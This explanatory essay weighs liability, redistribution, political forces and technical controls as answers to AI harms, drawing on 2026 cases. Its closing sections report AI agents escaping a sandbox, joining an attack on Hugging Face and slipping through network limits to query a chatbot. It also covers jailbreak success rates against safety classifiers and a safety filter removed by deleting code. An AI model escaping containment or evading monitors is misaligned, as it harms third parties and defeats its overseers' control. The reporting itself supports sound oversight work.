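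These lawsuits contributed to the company's bankruptcy, but nobody has shown how much. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that its chief executive also mentioned operational problems. Koebler reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without the legal costs.

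They may also have changed the product. In October 2025, as lawsuits mounted, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. The formula would predict this, although regulators were also pressing the company.

Bankruptcy weakens the threat of liability for what a company did beforehand. People with unpaid claims have to share what is left with other creditors, and a new owner may keep using the same models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a different way to remove the gain. State attorneys general asked the bankruptcy judge to keep some sensitive data, and the models trained on it, out of the sale. They cited cases such as a 2022 order that made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy any models it had built with data from children under 13. An order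 like this takes away a valuable asset without requiring a court to estimate its value, so it avoids the errors that worry Polinsky and Shavell. But a company that would probably escape such an order still gains on average, and destroying a model doesn't compensate anyone.

### Paying for disasters in advance

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks the limit on what companies can pay is the main obstacle to using liability against the worst AI risks. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. In *Noema* magazine, he imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any insurance, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the disaster could be even larger.

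Weil would have courts collect the money earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that the company can pay for. The court would then add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company had risked. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says developers should expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, and a court could collect almost none of it. The release also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related accident that costs $50 million. To make the developer expect to pay the missing $100 million, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident. A developer with $20 billion could pay that. If the catastrophe were ten times as likely, the punitive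 damages would have to be $100 billion, which the developer could not pay.

Weil would therefore combine punitive damages with other rules. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which he planned to argue for strict liability and for insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that might have to pay $100 billion would have good reason to inspect the developer, but insurers may not be willing to sell such a policy.

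Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability has a limited role, mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments set up proper regulation of advanced AI. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers put other people at risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he writes that most objections come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the political prospects of his plan. The companies that would have to pay do have a strong incentive to lobby against it.

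The plan has other weaknesses. A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and in the example a tenfold error in that probability changes the bill from $10 billion to $100 billion. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 200 times the compensation. A developer could also reduce its bill by preventing the small accidents without reducing the larger danger.

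Liability can still deter a developer even though the first serious accident might be the catastrophe itself, with no smaller case ever reaching a court. It works through what the developer expects before a release, and the developer can't know which accident will come first. But if a system is likely to behave well until it can do enormous harm, smaller accidents will be rare, and the punitive damages would have to be impossibly large.

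### What the law covers

The European Union is about to apply strict liability, with some exceptions, to much AI software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law, counts software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right.

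The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help Deborah Del Mastro recover her $5,400 from a voice-cloning company. A hospital could not claim for damage to the computers it uses in its work, although an injured patient could claim for the injury. A company can usually defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might protect the developer in the earlier example, whose model shut down a hospital through a flaw nobody foresaw.

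In the United States, people who sue over AI products still rely mainly on state law, and Weil regards the need to prove negligence as one of the two main gaps in that law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the bill and notes that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Such a rule might cover an agent that misled a lender by faking sales without its owner's knowledge. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that did what a fraudster asked, because the user intended that action even though the developer did not.

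### The grid and Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984) compares liability and regulation on four factors, none of which is intent or profit. Liability works better when companies know more about a risk than regulators do. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. The remaining factor is administrative cost, which often favours liability because courts act only after something has gone wrong. Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on the risks behind typical injury claims, and that governments should regulate activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

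These factors separate cases that fall in the same cell of the grid. Meta's scam advertisements and Anthropic's pirated books both belong in the cell for unintended, profitable harms. Character.AI's part in the deaths belongs there too, if the families are right that it neglected reasonable precautions.

| | Meta's scam advertisements | Anthropic's pirated books | Character.AI's chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
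| Who knows most about the risk? | The company | The company | The company |
| Can it pay? | Yes | Yes | Not a large judgment |
| Is it likely to face a lawsuit? | Less so, because the victims are scattered | Yes, authors could sue together | Yes, from families and states |
| Is the case expensive to decide? | Yes, for many separate losses | Less so, with one payment per book | Yes, each death needs its own proof |

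The grid would suggest liability in all three cases. The four factors help explain why liability produced a very large payment in one case, seemed cheap to the company in another, and may leave later victims with little in the third.

The grid is still useful because the factors leave out part of the deterrence formula. A company's ability to pay is *A*, and its chance of facing a lawsuit is a large part of *p*, but neither reveals *G*, which the question about profit covers. Someone who gains nothing that money can measure, such as the man who wants to poison his city, won't respond to damages even if he is rich and certain to be caught. The right liability rule also depends on the kind of profit. If a company profits only by skipping a known precaution, a negligence rule may be enough, but if the activity does too much harm even when everyone is careful, only strict liability makes the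 company take that harm into account.

Intent affects the other terms. Courts award punitive damages more readily for deliberate harm, which raises *D*. Insurers usually refuse to cover such harm, which lowers *A*. People who mean to do harm also tend to hide, which lowers *p*. Del Mastro's caller wanted money and so should respond to incentives, but suing him would be pointless unless she could find him and he had assets left to collect.

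The grid is also wrong to list only technical control for the developer whose model shut down the hospital. A strict liability rule without the European defence would make that developer pay even though it had skipped no precautions. The developer would then have a reason to look for unknown flaws, or to keep the model out of hospitals until it understood the model better.

Liability can't reach the insurer that lawfully replaced its claims clerks with software, because *D* is zero however rich the insurer is.

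## When redistribution works

The clerks the insurer replaced with software have nobody to sue, but a government could tax those who gained and pay the clerks. That can make up their whole loss only if the winners gained at least as much. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor suggested judging a change by whether the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never actually do so. The insurer's software might well pass this test. The ten firms that automated in the earlier example fail it, because together they end up 20 worse off and no transfer among them can make up the difference.

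### Taxes, funds and pledges

A government can tax capital, meaning the shares, machines and buildings that bring their owners an income. Most governments already tax profits, dividends and gains from selling shares. They would collect more from these taxes if AI shifted income from wages to profits, but less from taxes on wages. But capital moves more easily than people. For example, a company can report its profits in a country with lower taxes.

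Other proposals tax the use of AI. Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that if a robot does the work of someone who earned $50,000, the government should tax it at a similar level. Officials would then have to decide how many workers a piece of software had replaced. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a "token tax" in an interview with Axios. AI companies would pay perhaps 3% of their revenue from each use of a model. Revenue is easier to measure than the number of workers replaced, but if the companies took in $100 billion a year, the tax would raise only $3 billion, or about $9 for each person in the United States. It would also make AI more expensive for everyone, including cancer researchers.

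A tax on automation can sometimes prevent the harm instead of compensating for it. Each of the ten firms gains 2.5 by automating and costs the other nine a total of 4.5, so if all ten automate, each ends up with −2. If the government charged 3 to every firm that automated, none would automate, and each would end up with 0. The tax would succeed even though it collected nothing. But it would have to cover all ten firms, and a government can't tax a rival firm abroad in the same way.

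Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025) that the best thing to tax may change as AI advances. If people lose their wages but still do most of the spending, taxes on what they buy could raise much of the revenue. If AI systems later use a growing share of resources, taxes on human spending will raise too little, and governments may have to tax the AI systems directly.

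A public wealth fund owns shares or other investments on behalf of citizens. Norway puts its oil income into a fund that was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, and uses roughly the fund's expected return to pay for public services through the ordinary budget. Alaska's fund, which also began with oil money, sends residents a yearly payment that ranged from about $1,000 to about $3,300 between 2020 and 2025.

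In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a much larger fund. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the stock it collects into the fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) gives the fund an estimated value of $7 trillion and a first annual dividend of 5%, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each person in the country. The plan also includes money for housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

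A displaced clerk can't live on $1,000 a year. At the same rate of 5%, paying everyone $20,000 would take a fund of about $140 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year. Still, shares have an advantage over a fixed payment. If AI replaced most workers, the companies behind it would probably be worth far more, so the dividend would rise as wages fell. But the fund would miss much of the gain if competition among AI companies passed it on to chipmakers or to businesses that use AI, such as the insurer.

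The bill could also fail in court. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. The service also noted that President Trump had discussed government stakes in private AI companies with industry representatives, though nobody had published details by July.

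A company can also promise to share its profits even if no law requires it. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the damage the same AI might do.

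Such a pledge could work like income tax brackets. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, and a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of that, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on anything above. A company with $2.4 trillion in annual profit would owe $10.8 billion on the middle part and $240 billion on the rest. The total is about a tenth of its profit, or about $30 for every person on Earth.

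Companies might agree because the promise costs them little when they make it. If a company thinks it has one chance in a thousand of earning that much, its expected bill is only about $250 million, and it gains goodwill immediately. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way, in case taxes prove inadequate to share the profits of a few dominant AI companies. One reason it gives for sharing them is the gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag behind. A national fund does nothing about this gap. If American software replaced call-centre workers in Manila, they would receive no dividend from the Sanders fund but could benefit from a windfall clause.

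### How much a transfer can restore

Suppose AI raises a country's output from 100 to 150 while the share that goes to workers falls from 55% to 30%. Workers' income falls from 55 to 45, while owners' income rises from 45 to 105. A transfer of 10 from owners to workers would restore the workers' income and leave the owners with 95, more than twice what they had before.

| | Before AI | After AI | After a transfer of 10 | After a transfer of 37.5 |
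|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | 55 | 45 | 55 | 82.5 |
| Owners' income | 45 | 105 | 95 | 67.5 |

The transfer of 10 would take less than a tenth of what owners now receive. Workers might reasonably ask for more, since this transfer would leave them with no gain from an economy that had grown by half. Restoring their old *share* would require a transfer of 37.5, which would leave both groups 50% richer than before.

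The totals don't show which workers lost money. For example, 100 workers might each earn 0.55 before AI replaces 20 of them. Those 20 then earn nothing, while the other 80 get raises totaling 1, so workers as a group lose 10. If the government divides a transfer of 10 equally among all 100, each displaced worker receives 0.1, less than a fifth of their old pay. Paying the 20 their full former wages would cost only 11, but officials would have to work out which workers AI had replaced. Paying all 100 workers 0.55 would make that unnecessary but cost 55, which would still leave the owners with 50, slightly more than they started with.

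The last figure assumes that output stays at 150 when the government takes more than half of the owners' income. The owners might invest less or leave, and then there would be less to share. The example also treats workers and owners as different people, although many workers own some shares through their pensions.

Money can't replace everything people might lose. While the insurer needed its clerks, they could strike for better pay or refuse to reject honest claims. Payments equal to their old wages would not restore that power. No settlement could bring back Elaine Herzberg. If a disinformation campaign swings an election, paying every voter would not put the candidate who should have won in office. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence agencies reported signs of a covert online campaign for the leading candidate.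 The remedy was a new election the following May.

### Giving away the money and keeping the votes

Income and control often go together, because most shares carry both a claim on profits and a vote. Companies can separate the two, as Anthropic did when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock. One, Class F, is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide, but no right to profits.

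Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $14 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At that valuation they would give away about $78 billion, one of the largest voluntary transfers of wealth ever, and still keep all the votes attached to the Class F share. Public buyers of the ordinary shares can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes in total, and the filing warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

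Conversely, Anthropic business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which earn the same as ordinary shares but generally carry no vote. Anthropic has put Class N shares amounting to about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund, whose beneficiaries will receive income without control.

The founders' power has limits. A trust whose trustees don't answer to shareholders elects a majority of the board. The founders' share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Founder control might serve the public well if outside shareholders would otherwise push for quick profits at the expense of safety. That depends on how the founders use their votes, which giving away money doesn't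 determine.

Sanders's bill would transfer both income and control. The government would receive voting rights and seats on company boards, and a seven-member commission would oversee the fund. McNeal reports that the commission could block company decisions that hurt the public. These powers would give people more than income only if they could control the commission. A president who filled it with loyal members could gain influence over every leading AI company at once. That would make the kind of coup Davidson and colleagues fear easier, even if people still received their dividends.

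### Why would the owners keep paying?

Redistribution also has to last. Suppose a yearly transfer costs the owners 10, but refusing would cost them 30 through strikes, lost elections and unrest, so they pay. If machines later do the work and guard the buildings, refusing might cost them only 4. The payments would then continue only if the law still bound the owners or they wanted to pay for other reasons. Economists call this a *commitment problem*, in which someone makes a promise today that they will have no reason to keep later.

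In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this problem to explain why European elites gave ordinary people the vote. In their model, when revolution threatens, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor know that the rich may stop paying once the threat fades. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable because they can then keep taxes in place themselves.

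Commenters discussing Hadshar's *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* disagreed about whether AI would leave anyone able to enforce such a promise. One wrote that once states no longer need skilled workers and soldiers, nobody powerful enough to introduce a basic income will want to. Another thought that people who promise to share AI's benefits are mostly sincere, but that material incentives eventually override ideals. The commenter's example was European Christians, who had long opposed enslaving other Christians but found moral excuses for slavery when colonies in the Americas made it profitable.

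This second commenter imagined that payments might shrink without anyone openly cancelling them. People would receive an allowance that bought less each year as resources went to "worthier" uses. They would have fewer children, and some would riot, which the owners would treat as ingratitude. Each owner would only be using or defending their own property.

A more hopeful commenter pointed out that AI might create enormous wealth and that at least some of the people who control it will care about others. If saving everyone cost such an owner only a millionth of their fortune, they would have to be remarkably callous to refuse. But giving eight billion people $10,000 each per year would cost $80 trillion annually, which is a millionth of a fortune only if that fortune is over 600,000 times what the world now produces in a year. An owner who gave 1% would need about 70 times the world's annual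 output, which is still enormous but easier to imagine in a future with advanced AI.

Sceptics replied that people's fate would depend on which owner they relied on. Some owners would be kind and others cruel, and people without power could not choose between them. The hopeful commenter suggested that the altruists might set up protected areas where people could live. One critic asked why everyone would end up there and not under someone worse. Another accepted the argument but thought that altruists would have to seize control before competition among the owners shut them out, and that this seizure would amount to a coup.

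The pledges by Anthropic's founders are some reason for hope about redistribution, since people who may become very powerful have already promised to give away most of their money. But donors choose who receives their gifts and can usually change their minds about gifts they haven't yet made, and people who live on donations have no vote on how much they will get next year.

### What happened in oil states

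One commenter in the same discussion pointed to Norway, which was already a rich democracy when its oil wealth arrived. Even if natural resources made up 95% of Norway's economy, the commenter expected it to stay democratic and share enough for its poorest tenth to live better than the richest tenth of any major Western country today. The commenter reasoned that people who already have almost everything they want gain little from a coup. Someone replied that groups also seize power out of fear. If no faction needs the public any more, each may worry that its rivals will destroy it, and wealth would not reassure them.

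In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that governments with oil money could tax people lightly, spend generously and pay for stronger security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They compared each country with its own past over much longer periods and found that relying on oil did not generally make it more authoritarian.

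Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed their data in 2014 and found that the effect appeared around 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised the industry. After that, dictatorships with oil were less likely to become democracies. If this explanation is right, a ruler's control of the wealth did more damage than the wealth itself. Their finding mainly concerns dictators who stayed in power, so it doesn't contradict the claim that a rich democracy can survive a windfall.

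Rulers who don't depend on taxes can still share their money. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and schooling and charges them no income tax, although foreigners make up roughly nine in ten residents and do most of the work. If rulers paid only the people whose labour they needed, we would expect the opposite. Citizens can threaten the ruling family in ways that migrants can't, because the government can deport migrants. In early 2011, as revolts spread across the Arab world, the king of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new benefits, housing and public jobs. Payments like these seem to depend more on how much trouble people could cause than on how much work they do. If AI made policing cheap and reliable, people could lose that source of leverage too.

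Equatorial Guinea shows what can happen when citizens have little leverage to begin with. Oil made it one of the richest countries in Africa by output per person, yet most of its people stayed poor under a president who had seized power in 1979. All of these rulers still needed some people, at least oil engineers and soldiers, so even Equatorial Guinea is a milder test than a state that could run without people.

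Alaska's fund faced a smaller test in a working democracy. The state constitution protects the fund's money but does not guarantee the yearly payment. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of roughly twice that. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. The government had other uses for the money, and it cut the payment even though Alaskans were still needed and could still vote. A fund that people are meant to live on would therefore need stronger protection for its payments as well as its investments.

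### Who would fight it?

Knowing who profits from a harm might also help predict who will resist a remedy. Redistribution is an especially simple case because it takes money directly from those who gained. In the income example, the owners would rationally spend up to 10 a year to stop a transfer of 10.

People fight a law harder when fewer of them share its cost. Suppose a law would cost five companies $1 billion each and bring 300 million people a benefit worth $20 each. The benefits total $6 billion and the costs $5 billion. Yet each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while few people would give up an afternoon for $20. The companies may therefore block the law even though it would do more good than harm.

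In the 1970s the political scientist James Q. Wilson used this logic to sort policies into four types, by whether people see the costs and benefits as concentrated on a few or spread over many. The examples here apply his types to AI.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | Forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | The few block it unless a skilled campaigner rouses the public | A safety law for the largest AI companies, or the Sanders fund |
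| Many | A few | Client politics | It passes with little public attention | A federal law that frees AI companies from state rules |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Organised groups fight and often compromise | A limit on a data centre beside a town |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | It passes if most people want it | A small sales tax that funds an income for everyone |

Wilson called the first type entrepreneurial because somebody has to work to rouse a public that would otherwise stay quiet. The usual example is Ralph Nader, whose campaign against dangerous cars helped bring about a 1966 US safety law that the car industry had resisted.

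### Checking the forecast in 2026

For the US midterm elections in November 2026, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million from super PACs that want tougher AI rules or less industry influence, and $27.9 million from those that favour light regulation. Super PACs may raise unlimited money but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Wilson's logic would suggest that opponents of regulation spent more, because AI companies and investors have the most to lose from it.

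Much of the money for tougher rules also came from inside the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, which wants binding rules for advanced AI. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, helped fund the opposing network, Leading the Future. So companies that all profit from AI ended up on opposite sides. Anthropic's own position was mixed. Less than three weeks before the election, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the main bill then before Congress and thought business interests had won out.

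Leading the Future backed three candidates in competitive general-election races, by Gage's count, and all of them lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the group spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In a June primary in New York, it had spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, even though Public First spent about $15 million to help him. But the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little.

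Voters may have been rejecting Republicans more than AI money. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from them, and Public First's Democratic candidates won while most of its Republicans lost. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that the issue mostly hadn't changed whom people voted for, outside certain local contests.

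Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40. The votes were about AI's physical effects, not a party. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists what voters had to weigh, with jobs, investment and property taxes on one side and noise, water use and pressure on the electricity supply on the other. In Wilson's terms, both the company and its neighbours had a lot at stake, so one would expect a bargain. A ballot measure makes a bargain harder because people can only vote yes or no. It also weakens a company's usual advantage, because residents who would never lobby a senator can still vote.

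The 40 losses make the industry look weaker than it is. Opponents are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already organised, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, which has more than 200 operating data centres. But an October poll found that 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building more, so opposition extended beyond the towns that voted.

Congress fits the forecast better. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the three major bills on advanced AI were still only proposals on 4 December, and just one had a Republican backer. Wilson would have expected such bills to stall because their costs fall on a few companies. But most bills in Congress fail,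 including many that no industry opposes, so the delay alone doesn't show that AI companies caused it.

State legislatures have gone further. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Bores in New York and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law and won a seat in Congress in November, look like the political entrepreneurs in Wilson's theory.

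Wilson's forecast for client politics was less accurate. A federal ban on state AI rules would have given a few companies a large benefit and spread the burden over everyone else, so his theory predicted that it would pass quietly. Instead, in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill. None of the three bills under consideration in December 2026 would override stronger state laws. Wilson's forecast assumed an inattentive public, but people were paying attention by then.

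None of these contests directly tested redistribution. If Sanders's $7 trillion fund came to a vote, its benefits would be harder to call small and scattered. The fund amounts to about $20,000 for each person in the country, enough to make people pay attention. If the bill covered Anthropic, each founder would lose shares worth about $7 billion, most of which they have already promised to give away. They might have more reason to fight the government's new votes and board seats, because they have not promised to give up control.

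## When technical control works

Lawsuits and taxes work only on people who have money to lose. Technical control acts on an AI system or on access to it, so it can stop even someone who wants to poison his city and doesn't care what happens to him afterwards. The grid therefore pairs technical control with harms that nobody profits from. This pairing could be wrong, because technical control might also stop people who do harm for money, and it might fail against a harm nobody wants if a company saves money by leaving the control out.

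### What each measure prevents

Training affects what a model is inclined to do. A developer can train it to refuse certain requests, or remove material from its training data so that it performs badly at a harmful task. Safeguards are filters and monitors around the model that catch what training misses. Developers can also use access limits to stop dangerous people from using the model, and containment to block it from systems it shouldn't reach. Halting stops harm that has already begun.

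| Measure | What it prevents | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model doing harm, on request or for its own aims | The developer |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests and answers getting through | The developer and whoever hosts the model |
| Access limits | Dangerous people using the model | The developer, hosts and approved customers |
| Containment | The model reaching outside systems | The developer and the makers of software it relies on |
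| Halting | Harm continuing | Everyone who runs a copy |

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can do much of this alone. If it lets people download the model, it also needs their cooperation. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*). Even a model that nobody can download can be hard to halt. Large models run in data centres around the world that are built to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

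Containment can depend on people outside the company that builds the AI. While testing its own defences in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, but no new version had been released because nobody yet knew the bug was a security problem.

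Some of the most useful controls have nothing to do with AI. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It listed more than 40,000 within hours on a 2015 MacBook, and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, so limiting access to one company's model would not have stopped others from doing the same. Anderljung and Hazell think it is probably more important for chemical synthesis companies to screen their orders.

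### Blocking misuse without blocking everyone else

Spam filters are a technical control against people who want money. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it. Like a consent check on voice cloning, a spam filter works regardless of the sender's motive.

The difficulty is that almost any restriction on misuse also blocks some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the *misuse-use trade-off* and assess it with two ratios, which come to roughly this:

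value ratio = harm from misuse ÷ benefit from legitimate use

targetedness ratio = share of that harm prevented ÷ share of that benefit lost

If the product of the two ratios exceeds 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys, ignoring the cost of building it. Suppose that each day a model gives honest users benefits worth $1 million, and scammers use it to do $100,000 of damage. The value ratio is 0.1. In the last row of the table, the misuse is an attempt to build weapons, with an expected harm of $50 million a day.

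| Invented case | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Value ratio × targetedness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude filter against scams | 90%, or $90,000 | 10%, or $100,000 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |
| Precise filter against scams | 90%, or $90,000 | 1%, or $10,000 | 0.1 × 90 = 9 |
| Crude filter against weapons | 90%, or $45 million | 10%, or $100,000 | 50 × 9 = 450 |

This calculation depends on how much harm the misuse does and how well the filter picks it out, not on whether the wrongdoer profits. Motive still matters indirectly. Anderljung and Hazell list conditions that favour restricting what a model can do, and one is that later measures, such as punishment, don't work well enough. Punishment fails against the poisoner, so a crude filter may be worth having against him even though it would be a bad way to fight scams.

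In 2023, AI filters were often crude. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported tests of filters that check both requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. Of 10,000 synthetic attempts to trick the model into giving such help, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model took about 24% more computing power.

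If every successful attempt did equal harm and every refusal lost equal benefit, the targetedness ratio would be about 250. But the attempts were artificial, and determined people keep trying. In a public contest that Anthropic held afterwards, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels. A filter that stopped nearly all fraud would serve a bank well, but in the world Bostrom fears, where one person could destroy a city, even a few successes would be too many.

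Technical measures can also make other tools work better. A developer that records what its model produces, and for whom, can help the police trace a fraudster, which raises the chance of a penalty in the deterrence formula. Honest users can keep using the model as before, though they lose some privacy.

### One model in two versions

Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a question about the most effective ways to hack a particular network. It could come from a criminal or from someone the network's owner has hired to find its weaknesses. Knowing who is asking can make the purpose clear when the wording doesn't.

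Anthropic's releases of November 2026 use this idea. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. By August both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

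In the invented example, the crude scam filter cost honest users $100,000 a day. Suppose $80,000 of that fell on security researchers, and the developer gave them a version without the filter. The loss would drop to $20,000 and the combined ratio would rise from 0.9 to 4.5, with no improvement in the filter. This assumes that no approved researcher misuses the model and nobody steals an approved account.

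The arrangement also lets the developer decide who gets access. A large bank can apply more easily than a village clinic, though criminals attack both. And if the strongest capabilities stay with a few organisations, the rest of the world may find it harder to resist one of them. Sharing capable systems widely is one protection against an AI-enabled coup, so an access limit that stops someone from poisoning people could also help someone who is plotting a coup.

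### OpenAI's September pause

When a company's model does damage that nobody wanted, the company usually has to pay for prevention. OpenAI faced this problem twice in 2026. In July, thousands of agents it was testing escaped their *sandbox*, a sealed-off testing environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

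*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its rules. OpenAI put stronger barriers between its models and the internet and expanded the software that monitors them. If that software reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

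On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and began sending questions to a public chatbot. Stan reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

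Asking a chatbot questions is minor compared with July's attack, but OpenAI responded to it more drastically. It stopped running its most capable models altogether and abandoned the one that had got online. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company described further changes in November. A central system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is far quicker than September's two and a half hours, but the count starts only when someone gives the order, so staff who hesitate can still cause a long delay.

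Outsiders know less about how well the repairs work. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

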